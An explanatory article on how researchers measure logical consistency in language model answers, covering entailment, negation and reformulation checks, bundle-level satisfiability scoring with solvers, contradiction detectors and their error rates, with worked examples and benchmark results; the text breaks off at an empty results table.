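# Measuring logical consistency in language model reasoning

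## What does it mean for a model's answers to be logically consistent?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. Their answers are logically consistent when they could all be true at once. Researchers measure consistency separately from correctness because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether all cats are mammals and whether Tom is a cat, but "no" when asked whether Tom is a mammal. We can tell that at least one of the three answers is false without knowing anything about Tom.

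Real models have done almost exactly this. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites the question-answering model Macaw, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" Strictly, these answers are contradictory only if "a bird" in the second question means every bird. If the question is about what birds typically have, a wingless magpie is still possible, though odd. The cat example avoids this ambiguity because it uses the word "all".

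### Entailment, contradiction and validity

The vocabulary comes from formal logic. Premises entail a conclusion when every case that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true (Magnus, Button and colleagues, *forallx*). A case that makes the premises true but the conclusion false is a counterexample. For example, "All cats are mammals" and "Tom is a cat" entail "Tom is a mammal". Without the second premise, there is a counterexample, since Tom could be a goldfish.

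A contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all be true together. Otherwise, the set is satisfiable, meaning that at least one way of assigning true and false to its basic statements makes every statement in it true. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true together. So a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formal constraints is satisfiable, can also check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

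Any two of the three answers about Tom are satisfiable together, at least as far as their logical form goes, so comparing the answers two at a time would miss the inconsistency among all three. Further statements from the model can't remove the inconsistency, since adding statements to an unsatisfiable set never makes it satisfiable.

An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises. An argument can be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true, as Magnus and colleagues show with "London is in England, Beijing is in China,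 therefore Paris is in France."

"Sound inference" has a slightly different meaning in work on language models. It means reaching a conclusion from premises that entail it, by steps that are each valid, whether or not the premises are true. Entailment holds between sentences whether or not anyone notices it, whereas, as *forallx* puts it, "inference is something we do". A model can therefore output a conclusion that its premises entail without having inferred it from them, for example by guessing or by having picked up the answer from its training text.

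### How a reasoning benchmark scores answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. For each question, the researchers send the model a prompt, extract an answer from its response, and compare it with the gold label, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that match.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, generate their items by program. One of them runs, in simplified wording:

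- Either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs are capable of barking, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- Statement: fertilizers contain phosphorus. Is it true, false or uncertain?

The gold label is "true" because both branches of the "either" lead to the same conclusion. If the statement were the negation of that conclusion, the label would be "false". For "uncertain" items, the program picks a statement that the premises neither support nor contradict. With three options, random guessing scores about 33.3%. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on the 1,050 test items.

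"True" here means that the premises entail the statement, whether or not it is true in the world. Chen and colleagues mention the statement "doors are solids", which everyone would accept but which has the gold label "false" because the premises entail its negation. They do this to stop models from answering from general knowledge.

The third option makes the task more than sorting true statements from false ones. JustLogic follows an open-world rule, under which a statement is undetermined if the premises neither prove nor disprove it. Under a closed-world rule, any statement the premises fail to prove counts as false, so the same question can have a different gold label. Prompts may also add rules. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) includes a prompt for FOLIO, a benchmark of first-order logic problems, with an instruction to answer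 "uncertain" if the model's reasoning leads to conflicting conclusions. This instruction is sensible, but it departs from classical logic, in which unsatisfiable premises entail every statement.

Many benchmark prompts also ask for a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. A related, older task is natural language inference (NLI), which is labelling one text as entailed by, contradicted by or neutral towards another. A program trained on NLI can flag a likely contradiction between two free-text answers, where there is no "yes" or "no" to match.

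### Consistency, correctness and repetition

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2019 to 2025 and finds many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. The main definitions follow, each with examples of how a model can fail to meet it.

| Kind | What it requires | A failure |
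|---|---|---|
| Negation | Opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation | "True" for both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" |
| Transitivity | If X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, then X leads to Z | Birds have wings, magpies are birds, magpies have no wings |
| Symmetry | The same verdict when two items swap places, where order should not matter | Preferring whichever of two summaries comes first |
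| Semantic | The same answer to questions with the same meaning | "Yes" to a question and "no" to its paraphrase |
| Factual | Agreement with a source document or with known facts | A summary that adds an event missing from the original |
| Run-to-run | The same answer when the identical prompt is sent again | "Yes" on Monday, "no" on Tuesday |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the albatross answers to LLaMA-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. Only the first four rows concern logical relations between answers. Factual consistency is a different test because it compares answers with something outside the set. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that places every country on Earth at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square meter. If the model never contradicts itself, its answers are consistent but useless.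 A simpler example is a model that answers that all cats are reptiles, that Tom is a cat and that Tom is a reptile.

A model can also answer most questions correctly and still be inconsistent, which is common enough to have its own benchmark. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations whose correct answers are determined by the answer to the original. In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model running without extended reasoning, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families.

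In whole numbers, that is 346 correct base questions and 211 fully correct families, leaving 139 families with at least one error. Only four base questions were wrong. So in at least 135 families the model answered the original correctly and then missed a reformulation. Where the wrong answer was a definite "yes" or "no", the model had contradicted itself; where it was "cannot be determined", the mismatch is milder. Yet the model was far from hopeless overall. Gu and Chen's results for each type of rewriting imply that it got at least 90% of all 1,750 questions right. Errors spread thinly over many families spoil many families. (The 60.3% is an all-correct rate, which papers often simply call "consistency", as Johnson and Marasović (2023) do in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*)

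Logical consistency is also different from giving the same answer each time a question is repeated. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, governed by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this variation separately from logical consistency. They sampled ten answers to each comparison and recorded how often the answers matched the majority, which they call self-agreement. Self-agreement correlated strongly with transitivity across the models they tested. But a model that answers yes, yes and no about Tom in all ten runs has perfect self-agreement, even though its answers contradict each other in every run.

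Their results also show that a model can be logically consistent in one way but not in others. Mistral 7B, a small open model, judged which of two summaries was more coherent. In 95.1% of sampled groups of five summaries, its preferences contained no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries in the prompt, its judgment stayed the same only 59.9% of the time. When they negated the question, it correctly reversed its judgment only 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

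### Where a contradiction can appear

Rewording a single question is the simplest way to expose a contradiction. A model may answer "yes" to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and "no" to "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", even though the negations cancel and the questions are equivalent. Since the model answered the first question correctly, the error probably comes from how it handles "not" rather than from what it knows about cats.

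Contradictions can also arise across a bundle, a group of questions whose correct answers are logically related although the questions themselves ask about different things. The answers about Tom are of this kind. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, give a precise version. The model receives some premises P and labels each of several statements as entailed, contradicted or unknown. Each label becomes a commitment: "entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" commits it to neither. The bundle is consistent if

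P ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

is satisfiable, where c₁ to cₙ are the commitments and ∧ means "and". If P says that all cats are mammals and that Tom is a cat, then labelling "Tom is a mammal" as contradicted makes the whole formula unsatisfiable. Labelling it "unknown" would be an error, since the premises settle the matter, but it would not make the formula unsatisfiable. A model that answered "unknown" to everything could never fail this test, provided the premises themselves were satisfiable.

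*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) compares responses in pairs instead of checking the whole bundle. It tests moral reasoning by collecting three responses per scenario and translating each into statements of modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility). Comparing pairs will catch two responses that directly contradict each other, but it could miss a conflict that appears only when all three are taken together, like the one about Tom.

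A model's written reasoning can contradict itself even when there is only one question. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model was asked who "she" is in the sentence "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." The model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, but two steps later it concluded that "she" was the cleaner. A chain of thought also often includes guesses that the model later takes back, and these should not be counted as contradictions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts a contradiction in the final response shown to the user only if an assessor can find two specific passages about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true. The model must not have withdrawn either passage or presented it as an alternative.

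Finally, a model's reasoning can be consistent with itself but contradict its answer. Another pronoun question in the 2023 study concerns a guard who was a big fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model's reasoning attributed the novels to the writer, but it answered that "he" meant the guard. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, test for such mismatches by removing the final answer and having a person or another model judge which answer the remaining text supports. They count the case as inconsistent if that answer differs from the model's own or if the text supports no specific answer.

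That last clause widens the term. Reasoning that fails to support an answer need not contradict it, just as "London is in England" does not contradict "Paris is in France". The 2023 study stretches it further and labels as "self-contradictory" any wrong reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Both problems are worth measuring, but rates from these studies are not rates of contradiction in the logician's sense. (Whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer is a further question, known as faithfulness.)

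### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

The term "self-consistency" is confusing because it has two meanings in this field. Lin and colleagues use it for the absence of contradictions in a model's reasoning, which is roughly what an outsider would expect. It is also the name of a popular method for getting better answers, but that method does not check for contradictions.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question instead of one, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most frequent answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

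The vote takes place separately for each question, though, and nothing connects the winning answers to one another. Voting can even create a contradiction that was not there before. Suppose a model answers the three questions about Tom in three separate runs:

| | Are all cats mammals? | Is Tom a cat? | Is Tom a mammal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
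| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each run is consistent on its own. In run 2 Tom is not a cat, and in run 3 some cats are not mammals, so neither run rules out that Tom is not a mammal. But the majority answers together form the contradiction from the start of this section. Salla and colleagues point out the same weakness and describe a variant that addresses it. A solver first discards any sampled answer that contradicts the answers already accepted, and the vote is held among the remaining answers.

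## How are contradictions between related answers counted?

Researchers test for contradictions with reformulations and bundles of questions. Six checks are standard:

| Check | First question | Second question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is it true that Tom is a mammal? | Is it false that Tom is a mammal? | Opposite |
| Double negation | Is it true that Tom is a mammal? | Is it false that Tom is not a mammal? | Same |
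| Contrapositive | If it is raining, the ground is wet. It is raining. Is the ground wet? | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. It is raining. Is the ground wet? | Same |
| Reversed comparison | Amy is in front of Bob, who is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan? | Dan is behind Bob, who is behind Amy. Is Amy in front of Dan? | Same |
| Transitivity | Is A better than B? Is B better than C? | Is A better than C? | "Yes", if both earlier answers are "yes" |
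| Paraphrase | Is Tom a mammal? | Does Tom belong to the mammals? | Same |

A model that answers "yes" to everything passes five of these six checks and fails only the negation check. A benchmark without pairs of questions that require opposite answers can therefore give a perfect score to a model that ignores the question.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 prompts about inferences with words like "probably" and "must". Most of the models favored "yes" or "no" whatever the logic required. The researchers therefore scored each model by its accuracy on items where "yes" is correct or its accuracy on items where "no" is correct, whichever was lower. Only nine models beat random guessing on that score.

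Accuracy also depends on how the negation is worded. Hasan and colleagues found differences of up to 64 percentage points between questions that use a negative adjective ("Is it incorrect that...?") and questions with the same meaning that use "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). To an English speaker, "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. Some failures on negation checks may therefore come from how people use questions in conversation rather than from trouble with logic.

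Rewrites also differ in difficulty. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, after ordinary supervised training on problems stated with "if... then". The model's prediction changed in 25.7% of cases when "if P then Q" became "not P, or Q", and in 18.4% of cases for double negation. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that consistency on transitivity and implication often fell as models grew, in all three model families tested.

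### Scoring three items by hand

The formula of Liu and colleagues for negation applies to a model that compares items two at a time:

s_neg = (1 / (|X| × (|X| − 1))) × Σ 1[F⁻(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ¬F(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

X is the set of items and |X| is its size. F is the model's verdict on the original question, F⁻ is its verdict on the negated question, and ¬F is the opposite of the original verdict. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the two sides match and 0 when they don't. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items, so "A shown before B" and "B shown before A" count separately. The score is the share of ordered pairs where the model reverses its verdict, as it should, when the question is negated.

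Suppose a model compares three summaries, A, B and C. That makes six ordered pairs:

| Order shown | Which is more coherent? | Which is less coherent? | Reversed correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B | Yes |
| B, A | A | B | Yes |
| A, C | A | A | No |
| C, A | C | A | Yes |
| B, C | B | C | Yes |
| C, B | C | C | No |

The negation score is 4/6, or 67%. Whenever C is in the pair, the model calls whichever summary comes first more coherent, so only one of the three pairs gets the same verdict in both orders, a score of 33%. The model ranks the summaries A, B, C when the alphabetically earlier one comes first, and C, A, B when the order is swapped. Neither set of answers contains a cycle, so transitivity is 100% in both cases. A paper that reports a single "consistency" figure could therefore give 67%, 33% or 100% for the same answers.

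Whether a technique seems to improve consistency can also depend on the check. When Liu and colleagues had ten models from 2023 and 2024 write out their reasoning before comparing summaries, transitivity scores fell for all ten. DeepSeek's V2 chat model, for example, dropped from 93.1% to 79.4%. Negation scores rose for some models and fell for others. The researchers suspect that writing out their reasoning led the models to apply different standards to different comparisons.

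### Checking "and", "or" and "not" against facts

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to compound statements. The models they test accept or reject facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A model is consistent on "p and q" if it accepts that statement exactly when it accepts both p and q. It is consistent on "p or q" if it accepts that statement exactly when it accepts at least one of them.

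Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, failed this check when it accepted the combined claim that artistic gymnastics is played in Brazil and was a sport at the 2012 Summer Olympics, but rejected the first half on its own.

These measures can differ greatly from accuracy. On "and" questions from one database, Llama-2 7B was right only 26% of the time but consistent 71% of the time. Its answer to a whole question could be wrong but still consistent with a wrong answer about one of the parts.

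The negation measure can count compatible answers as contradictory. To negate a fact, Ghosh and colleagues replace its object with a false one, so "the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" becomes a claim that the capital is some other place. Their formula counts rejecting both claims as inconsistent, but a person who thinks the capital is a third city, such as Da Nang, could reject both without contradiction. Accepting both isn't always contradictory either. One of their pairs has the Golden Globe for Best Director honoring two different films, which is possible because the award is given every year.

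In practice, this score provides almost no information beyond accuracy. A pair counts as inconsistent when exactly one of its two answers is wrong. If a model almost never gets both wrong, its consistency will be about 1 minus twice its error rate. Before any extra training, this estimate is within two percentage points of the reported score for all three models on all three databases. For instance, Llama-2 13B had 90% accuracy on one database, which predicts 80% consistency, and its reported score was 81%.

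### Which cases belong in the denominator?

Many logical constraints have the form "if L, then R". When a model's answers don't satisfy L, called the antecedent, the constraint holds automatically and the model gets credit for nothing. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, therefore define two violation rates. With a single constraint they are:

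- Global violation rate = cases where L holds and R fails ÷ all cases
- Conditional violation rate = cases where L holds and R fails ÷ cases where L holds

The global and conditional rates can rank models in opposite orders. For example, one model might accept the antecedent in 100 of 1,000 cases and break the rule in 50 of those, giving a global rate of 5% and a conditional rate of 50%. Another might accept the antecedent in 800 of 1,000 cases and break the rule in 80 of those, giving rates of 8% and 10%. The first model has the lower global rate only because it rarely accepts the antecedent. If a model never accepted the antecedent, its global rate would be zero and its conditional rate would be undefined.

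Li and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, for natural language inference and found a gap between two measures of its inconsistency. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. BERT broke this rule in 18.6% of 100,000 sentence pairs, but in 60.3% of the pairs where it reported a contradiction in at least one direction. The two rates imply that about 69% of the pairs passed because BERT reported no contradiction in either direction.

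Even the conditional rate is easy to misread. Li and colleagues describe the 60% as the chance that, if BERT calls one ordering of a pair a contradiction, it judges the reverse ordering differently. But their formula divides by the number of pairs, so a pair in which BERT calls both orderings contradictions counts only once, even though it contains two contradiction verdicts. Counting each verdict separately lowers the figure to about 43%.

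Pooling several rules also changes the result. If P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. A BERT model broke this rule in about 46% of the triples where it predicted both the entailment and the contradiction. But the conditional rate for transitivity was only about 15%, because Li and colleagues pooled this rule with three others. Two of those three are easier to satisfy because they forbid only one of the three possible labels.

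Another option is to calculate the rate only over questions the model answered correctly in their original form. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They built 105,048 examples from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated each with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They then measured how often the model's answer changed when it had answered the original correctly.

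The models often repeated their original answer when "not" was added to the question. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7% of these cases on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%, and the range across all eight models was 37.4% to 71.1%. When the models did change their answer, they nearly always named something of the right kind, such as another city. Answering "Madrid" to both versions is a contradiction, even though the questions are strange and a model might treat "not" as a typing mistake.

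These rates cover only question pairs where the model answered the original correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna got only 52.3% of the originals right, so the repetitions that Yoon and colleagues counted make up very roughly a quarter of its question pairs. They did not count pairs where it repeated a wrong answer. The advantage of this restriction is that ignorance of the original fact can't explain the failures.

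The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. The researchers intervened on the internal computations of four open models and traced this to how the models handle "not". The word weakens retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favored alternative, such as "Paris". People seem to recall the original answer to exclude it, but these models mostly suppress it, and the suppression can be too weak when the model's confidence in "Madrid" is very high.

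### All five answers must be correct

Gu and Chen's 350 families, called CRTBench, cover seven kinds of logic problem, with 50 families for each. The problems include syllogisms, nested negations and conditional fallacies, such as concluding that an animal is a dog because dogs are mammals and the animal is a mammal. Every family has a double negation, a negated question and two other rewrites that depend on the kind of problem. Those two come from contrapositives (290 families), passive voice (300), quantifier rewrites (60) and De Morgan's laws (50), which turn "not both P and Q" into "not P, or not Q". The passive voice is a control because it changes the wording but not the logic. Gu and Chen reviewed the questions and labels by hand but did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

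The family score in the table is the percentage of families with all five answers correct. Each column after it gives the percentage of families where the model answered both the original and that column's rewrite correctly. "High" means the model ran with high reasoning effort, which lets it work longer before answering.

| Model (tested April 2026) | Original | Family | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation | Passive |
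|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

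GPT-5.4-mini's low family score comes mostly from two kinds of rewrite. Converted to whole numbers, its failures include 80 contrapositives and 54 double negations, compared with 19 negations and four passives. Gu and Chen conclude that logical operations, not surface wording, cause the failures. That is probably right for this model, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as badly on passives as on double negations. The paper's labels are also imprecise. In one nested-negation family, the "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which is a question about a hypothetical speaker.

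More reasoning effort greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's family score, to 85.4%, but telling it to think step by step barely helped (61.7%). For the larger GPT-5.4, high effort raised the score on nested negation from 50% to 94% but left the overall score unchanged, because a sharp drop on questions about "all" and "some" canceled the gains.

The all-five rule fails a family if any of its five answers is wrong, so it doesn't measure contradiction directly. A model that gets all five wrong by denying throughout that cats are mammals also fails, even though its answers are consistent with each other.

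Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep these outcomes apart. Their problems describe people standing in a line, and each comes in two versions, with "Amy is in front of Bob" in one becoming "Bob is behind Amy" in the other. For each pair of versions, the model gets both right (R), both wrong (D) or exactly one right (U). As shares of all pairs, these add up to 1, and they give two familiar scores:

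- Accuracy = R + U/2
- Agreement between versions = R + D

GPT-5-mini's results show why the split is useful. The model got one version right and the other wrong in about a third of the pairs (U = 32.9%), yet its accuracy was similar on the original versions (70.0%) and the reversed ones (72.0%). The changes nearly canceled out because it got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the reversed version right in 314.

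Reasoning effort also affected agreement. On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time with no reasoning and 99.4% at high effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people, agreement was only 67.0% at high effort but 82.5% at low effort, even though low effort was less accurate on both versions. Jiang and Zhai's chance-corrected score for that low-effort setting is close to zero, which fits a model that gives the same word nearly every time.

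### Repeats and variants together

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy, covers 18 models, including some of the newest. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every prompt six times. The paper compares the usual single-try score with pass^4, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct.

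If a model gets c of its six tries at a prompt right, its pass^4 is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct tries, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, although the single-try score is 83%. The family score multiplies the pass^4 of all four prompts, so one wrong try in an otherwise perfect family also lowers the family score to 33%.

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Single try | Four tries at one prompt | Four tries at all four prompts |
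|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Crediting Opus 5.5 for every try on which it gave no answer would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

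Failures mostly don't cluster within families, though they should if models fail because they lack an ability. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four prompts had been independent, its family score would have been 77.4%, not far below the actual 80.5%. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts a model never got right and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

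Less of this is logical inconsistency than the headline suggests. Variants can have different correct answers, so a model can fail a family without contradicting itself. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and only two of the 136 families test logical deduction. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during construction, so the scores don't estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score on math and algorithmic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

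### Finding contradictions in free text

Fixed rules can usually extract the answers to yes-or-no questions. Gu and Chen's program looks for a phrase such as "Answer: Yes", then for wording like "cannot be determined" near the end, and finally for any other sign of "yes" or "no". It failed to find an answer in only five responses, all from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the answers it did extract may still be wrong, so someone should compare a sample of them with the original responses. Researchers should also report how they handle unreadable responses, since Gu and Chen leave them out while Kelly and colleagues count an empty response as wrong.

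Finding contradictions in longer answers requires a detector that can recognize them in ordinary prose. The detector's precision is the share of flagged contradictions that are real, and its recall is the share of real contradictions that it flags. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a study of contradictions within legal documents, an NLI model had 81.6% recall but only 37.3% precision, so most of the contradictions it flagged were not real. A language model acting as judge reached 76.3% recall and 74.4% precision. These recall figures may be too high, because the human annotators worked from the pooled output of the detectors, so a contradiction that every detector missed would not lower any detector's recall.

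NLI models have trouble when a contradiction depends on context outside the two sentences being compared. *CLASH* (2026) compared an NLI model with a two-stage system built on language models, using three collections of policy documents. The two-stage system had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) between 0.84 and 0.92, compared with 0.33 to 0.61 for the NLI model. Asking a language model to list all the contradictions in a whole document produced seven to eight false alarms for every real contradiction.

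An NLI model therefore needs to be tested on the same kind of text, and in the same language, as the answers it will be used on. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested whether NLI could recover people's verdicts from their written reasons. It recovered 81% to 88% of verdicts in six languages but 56% in Yoruba, which the researchers then left out of their NLI results.

Model judges also need to be compared with human labels. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) selected its judge from 13 candidates by testing them on sentence pairs where at least 80% of 100 annotators had chosen the same label. This makes the labels trustworthy but leaves out the ambiguous pairs, on which a judge is most likely to go wrong. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges' agreement with people varied greatly between datasets. It also found that the same judge gave inconsistent ratings across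 repeated runs, so a judge should score the same items more than once.

An audit should cover the pairs a detector passes as well as those it flags. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the responses their judge had marked wrong, and it rated only 3% of them as possibly correct. But that audit couldn't reveal wrong answers the judge had accepted.

False alarms matter most when contradictions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs of answers are contradictory, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 16 real contradictions and 49 false ones, for a reported rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. If a human audit has measured both error rates, researchers can undo the damage by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between the detector's recall and its false-alarm rate:

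(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

*EvidentialRAG* (2026) used a simpler correction, shifting its judge's scores by the average error found in a human audit of 200 items. This changed its two main measures of conflict by at most two percentage points. The judge and the human auditors both rated four things, and they agreed least often about contradiction, at 88.5% of the time.

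## How is consistency measured across a whole set of answers?

As the answers about Tom showed, every pair in a set can be compatible while the whole set is contradictory. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives another example with three statements: a train arrives at 8 or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Each pair is true for some arrival time (9, 8 or 10), but no time makes all three true.

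Checking statements three at a time can still miss contradictions that involve more of them. Suppose one statement lists ten possible times and ten more statements each rule out one of those times. The eleven statements contradict each other, yet any ten of them are compatible. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a more extreme case, which works like a row of light switches. Each claim says that a switch is in the same position as the one before it, or in the opposite position, and a final claim says that the last switch matches the first. The claims are consistent only if the number of "opposites" is even, so changing any one claim from "same" to "opposite", or the reverse, changes whether the whole set is consistent.

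Pairwise checking also takes much more computation as the number of claims grows. There are 435 pairs among 30 claims and 4,950 among 100, as He and colleagues calculate. False alarms become more likely too. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one pair in a consistent set of 30 claims.

### Checking a case file with a solver

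Salla and colleagues instead check all the answers together. Their benchmark consists of 390 "case files", each a set of premises with several related questions. The cases include seating plans, schedules, access rules and diagnoses with missing information. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads the premises and labels a statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown.
2. A language model translates that label into a formal commitment, or into none if the label is "unknown".
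3. A program adds the commitment to the premises and to the commitments from earlier answers.
4. A solver checks whether the combined formula is satisfiable. If it isn't, the solver can also pick out a group of commitments that clash.

For example, the premises might be that exactly one of Ann, Bob and Cal has the key and that Ann does not have it.

| Step | Statement | Model's answer | Commitment | Still satisfiable? |
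|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann has the key | Contradicted | Ann doesn't have it | Yes |
| 2 | Bob has the key | Contradicted | Bob doesn't have it | Yes |
| 3 | Cal has the key | Contradicted | Cal doesn't have it | No |
| 4 | Bob or Cal has the key | Entailed | Bob or Cal has it | No |
| 5 | Ann or Bob has the key | Unknown | None | No |

Three of the five answers are correct (1, 4 and 5). Salla and colleagues define four scores for consistency:

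- **Set consistency rate** is the share of bundles whose answers are jointly satisfiable after the last question. This bundle fails, so on its own it scores 0%.
- **Prefix consistency** is the share of steps at which the answers so far are satisfiable. Here it is 2/5, or 40%.
- **Contradiction density** is the share of steps at which a satisfiable formula becomes unsatisfiable. That happens only at step 3, so it is 1/5, or 20%.
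- **Revision cost** is the smallest number of commitments that must change to make the formula satisfiable again. Here it is 1, since withdrawing either answer 2 or answer 3 is enough.

Prefix consistency depends on the order of the questions. If the question about Cal came last, the same five answers would score 80% instead of 40%. The set consistency rate and the revision cost would stay the same.

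Contradiction density adds little information beyond the set consistency rate. A bundle can become unsatisfiable only once, so with n questions its density is either 0 or 1/n. Salla and colleagues report densities of 12% to 22% after a solver-based repair step, in domains where 88% to 93% of bundles end up consistent. But with at least five questions per bundle, the density in those domains should be at most about 2.4%. The reported densities probably include contradictions that the repair step then removed.

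### How often did models contradict themselves?

The models answered each question separately, and without repair their answers often contradicted each other. In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy and the second is the set consistency rate. "Direct" means the model gave only a label, "reasoning" means it wrote a chain of thought first, and "vote" means the most common label among 20 sampled answers.

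| Model (published April 2026) | Direct | Reasoning | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
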